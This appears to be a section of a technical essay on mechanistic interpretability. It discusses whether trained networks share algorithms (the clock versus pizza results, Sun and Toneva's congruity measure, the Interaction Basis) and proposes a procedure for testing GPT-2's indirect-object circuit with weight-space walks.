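Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the hidden units formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than the circle expected from the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally.

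This is good evidence that the two kinds of network share their early steps. But they still differ in ways that Zhong and colleagues measured, such as how strongly the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm, so a claim about a circuit has to specify that level of detail before anyone can test it.

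### Comparing algorithms without writing them down

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They call this interpretive equivalence. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

One way to test whether two networks use different algorithms is to make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm alone. Researchers then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activity into another's and back. If each network is reliably closer by this measure to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably use different algorithms.

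Each round makes one comparison from each network's side. If a network's own variant is at least as close as the other network in s comparisons over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. Congruity is 0 if the variants win all 20 and 1 if they win 10, the number expected by chance.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the 600 networks from the first section, which detect permutations using six hand-written algorithms. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four algorithms that sort the list, but only 0.01 between those four and the two that count. Tests of input invariance can miss this distinction between sorting and counting algorithms.

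They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on indirect object identification. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but for trained networks it still needs a circuit to show which parts are safe to change. If several circuits fit, the choice among them could affect the result. Walks can also change hidden activity far more than these variants do, so low congruity between an anchor and the end of a walk might reflect the change in activity rather than a new algorithm.

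### Removing the freedom before interpreting

Another approach is to rewrite a network so that irrelevant differences between equivalent networks disappear. Bushnaq and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and identified three sources of freedom in the weights:

- **Dependent activity:** if some units' activity is always a fixed combination of other units' activity, outgoing weight can move between them, as it does between A and B.
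- **Dependent gradients:** if later layers ignore some direction of hidden activity, the incoming weights can change the activity in that direction.
- **ReLUs that switch on together:** if two ReLUs are on for exactly the same inputs, they act as one linear function, and there are many ways to divide it between them.

Their proposed Interaction Basis describes each layer in new coordinates that remove the first two kinds of freedom. They expected features in these coordinates to interact more sparsely, making the network easier to interpret.

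The group tested a version of this in a companion paper released at the same time, *The Local Interaction Basis*. Its method produced sparser interactions than a standard method in networks for modular addition and image classification, but did not substantially improve on that method in language models. The group concluded that its method was not yet suitable for large language models.

Removing all the freedom would remove too much, because the rewritten network, like the knowledge matrix, could not show which of several equivalent algorithms the original network uses.

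### Using a walk to test a circuit claim

Nobody appears to have used a walk to test a circuit in a language model, so the following procedure is a proposal. It uses GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects as an example.

1. **Measure the anchor.** Record how well the circuit works alone and how much its removal hurts. Repeat the circuit search several times to see how much the result varies without any change in the weights.
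2. **Fix the outputs.** Hold the scores for the next word on sentences with indirect objects, and on ordinary text so that the model's other abilities survive.
3. **Walk.** Run some undirected walks and some that try to break the circuit. The circuit's preference for the right name, with everything else switched off, has a gradient, so HNC can lower it while holding the full model's outputs.
4. **Test the original circuit.** Run the same connections with their new weights, on new sentences.
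5. **Search again.** Use the same method and settings as in the first step.
6. **Compare.** Run each circuit's connections in both networks, and compare the differences with those between repeated searches at the anchor.

The second step would be feasible for a small model. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next words, so 200 sentences would fix about 10 million scores. The smallest version has 124 million weights, so the weights could still change in many ways, although the ordinary text would rule out some of them.

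The results could support several conclusions:

| Original circuit after the walk | New search | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Finds the same range of circuits as before | The walk found no counterexample |
| Fails | Finds the same steps in other parts | The location depends on the weights, but the algorithm may not |
| Fails | Finds different steps | The outputs do not determine the algorithm |
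| Fails | Finds no small circuit | The computation has spread out, or the search has failed |

A circuit can also fail for a trivial reason. Suppose the walk makes a part outside the circuit add 5 to a score on every input, and a bias inside the circuit subtract 5. The full network's output is unchanged, but setting the outside part to zero now lowers the score by 5. Replacing the part's activity with its average avoids this, so a careful test would use both kinds of replacement.

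Telling the second row of the table from the third requires checking the steps themselves. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) do this by writing the explanation as a program and translating the network's activity into the program's variables. They then check how often each step gives the right result, both on its own and after all the earlier steps, and whether the network still gives the same answers when the program replaces part of it. During a walk, one could apply these checks twice, once with the translation fixed at the anchor, to see whether the computation is still in the same place and form, and once with the translation refitted, to see whether the same steps still happen anywhere.

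A sensible first test would be a network whose algorithm changes in a known way. Such a network could run the sorting and counting algorithms side by side, with output weights that add up to a constant, as for A and B. Moving weight from one algorithm to the other would change which one the network relies on without changing its answers. If the procedure missed that change, finding no change in GPT-2 would be little evidence that none had occurred.
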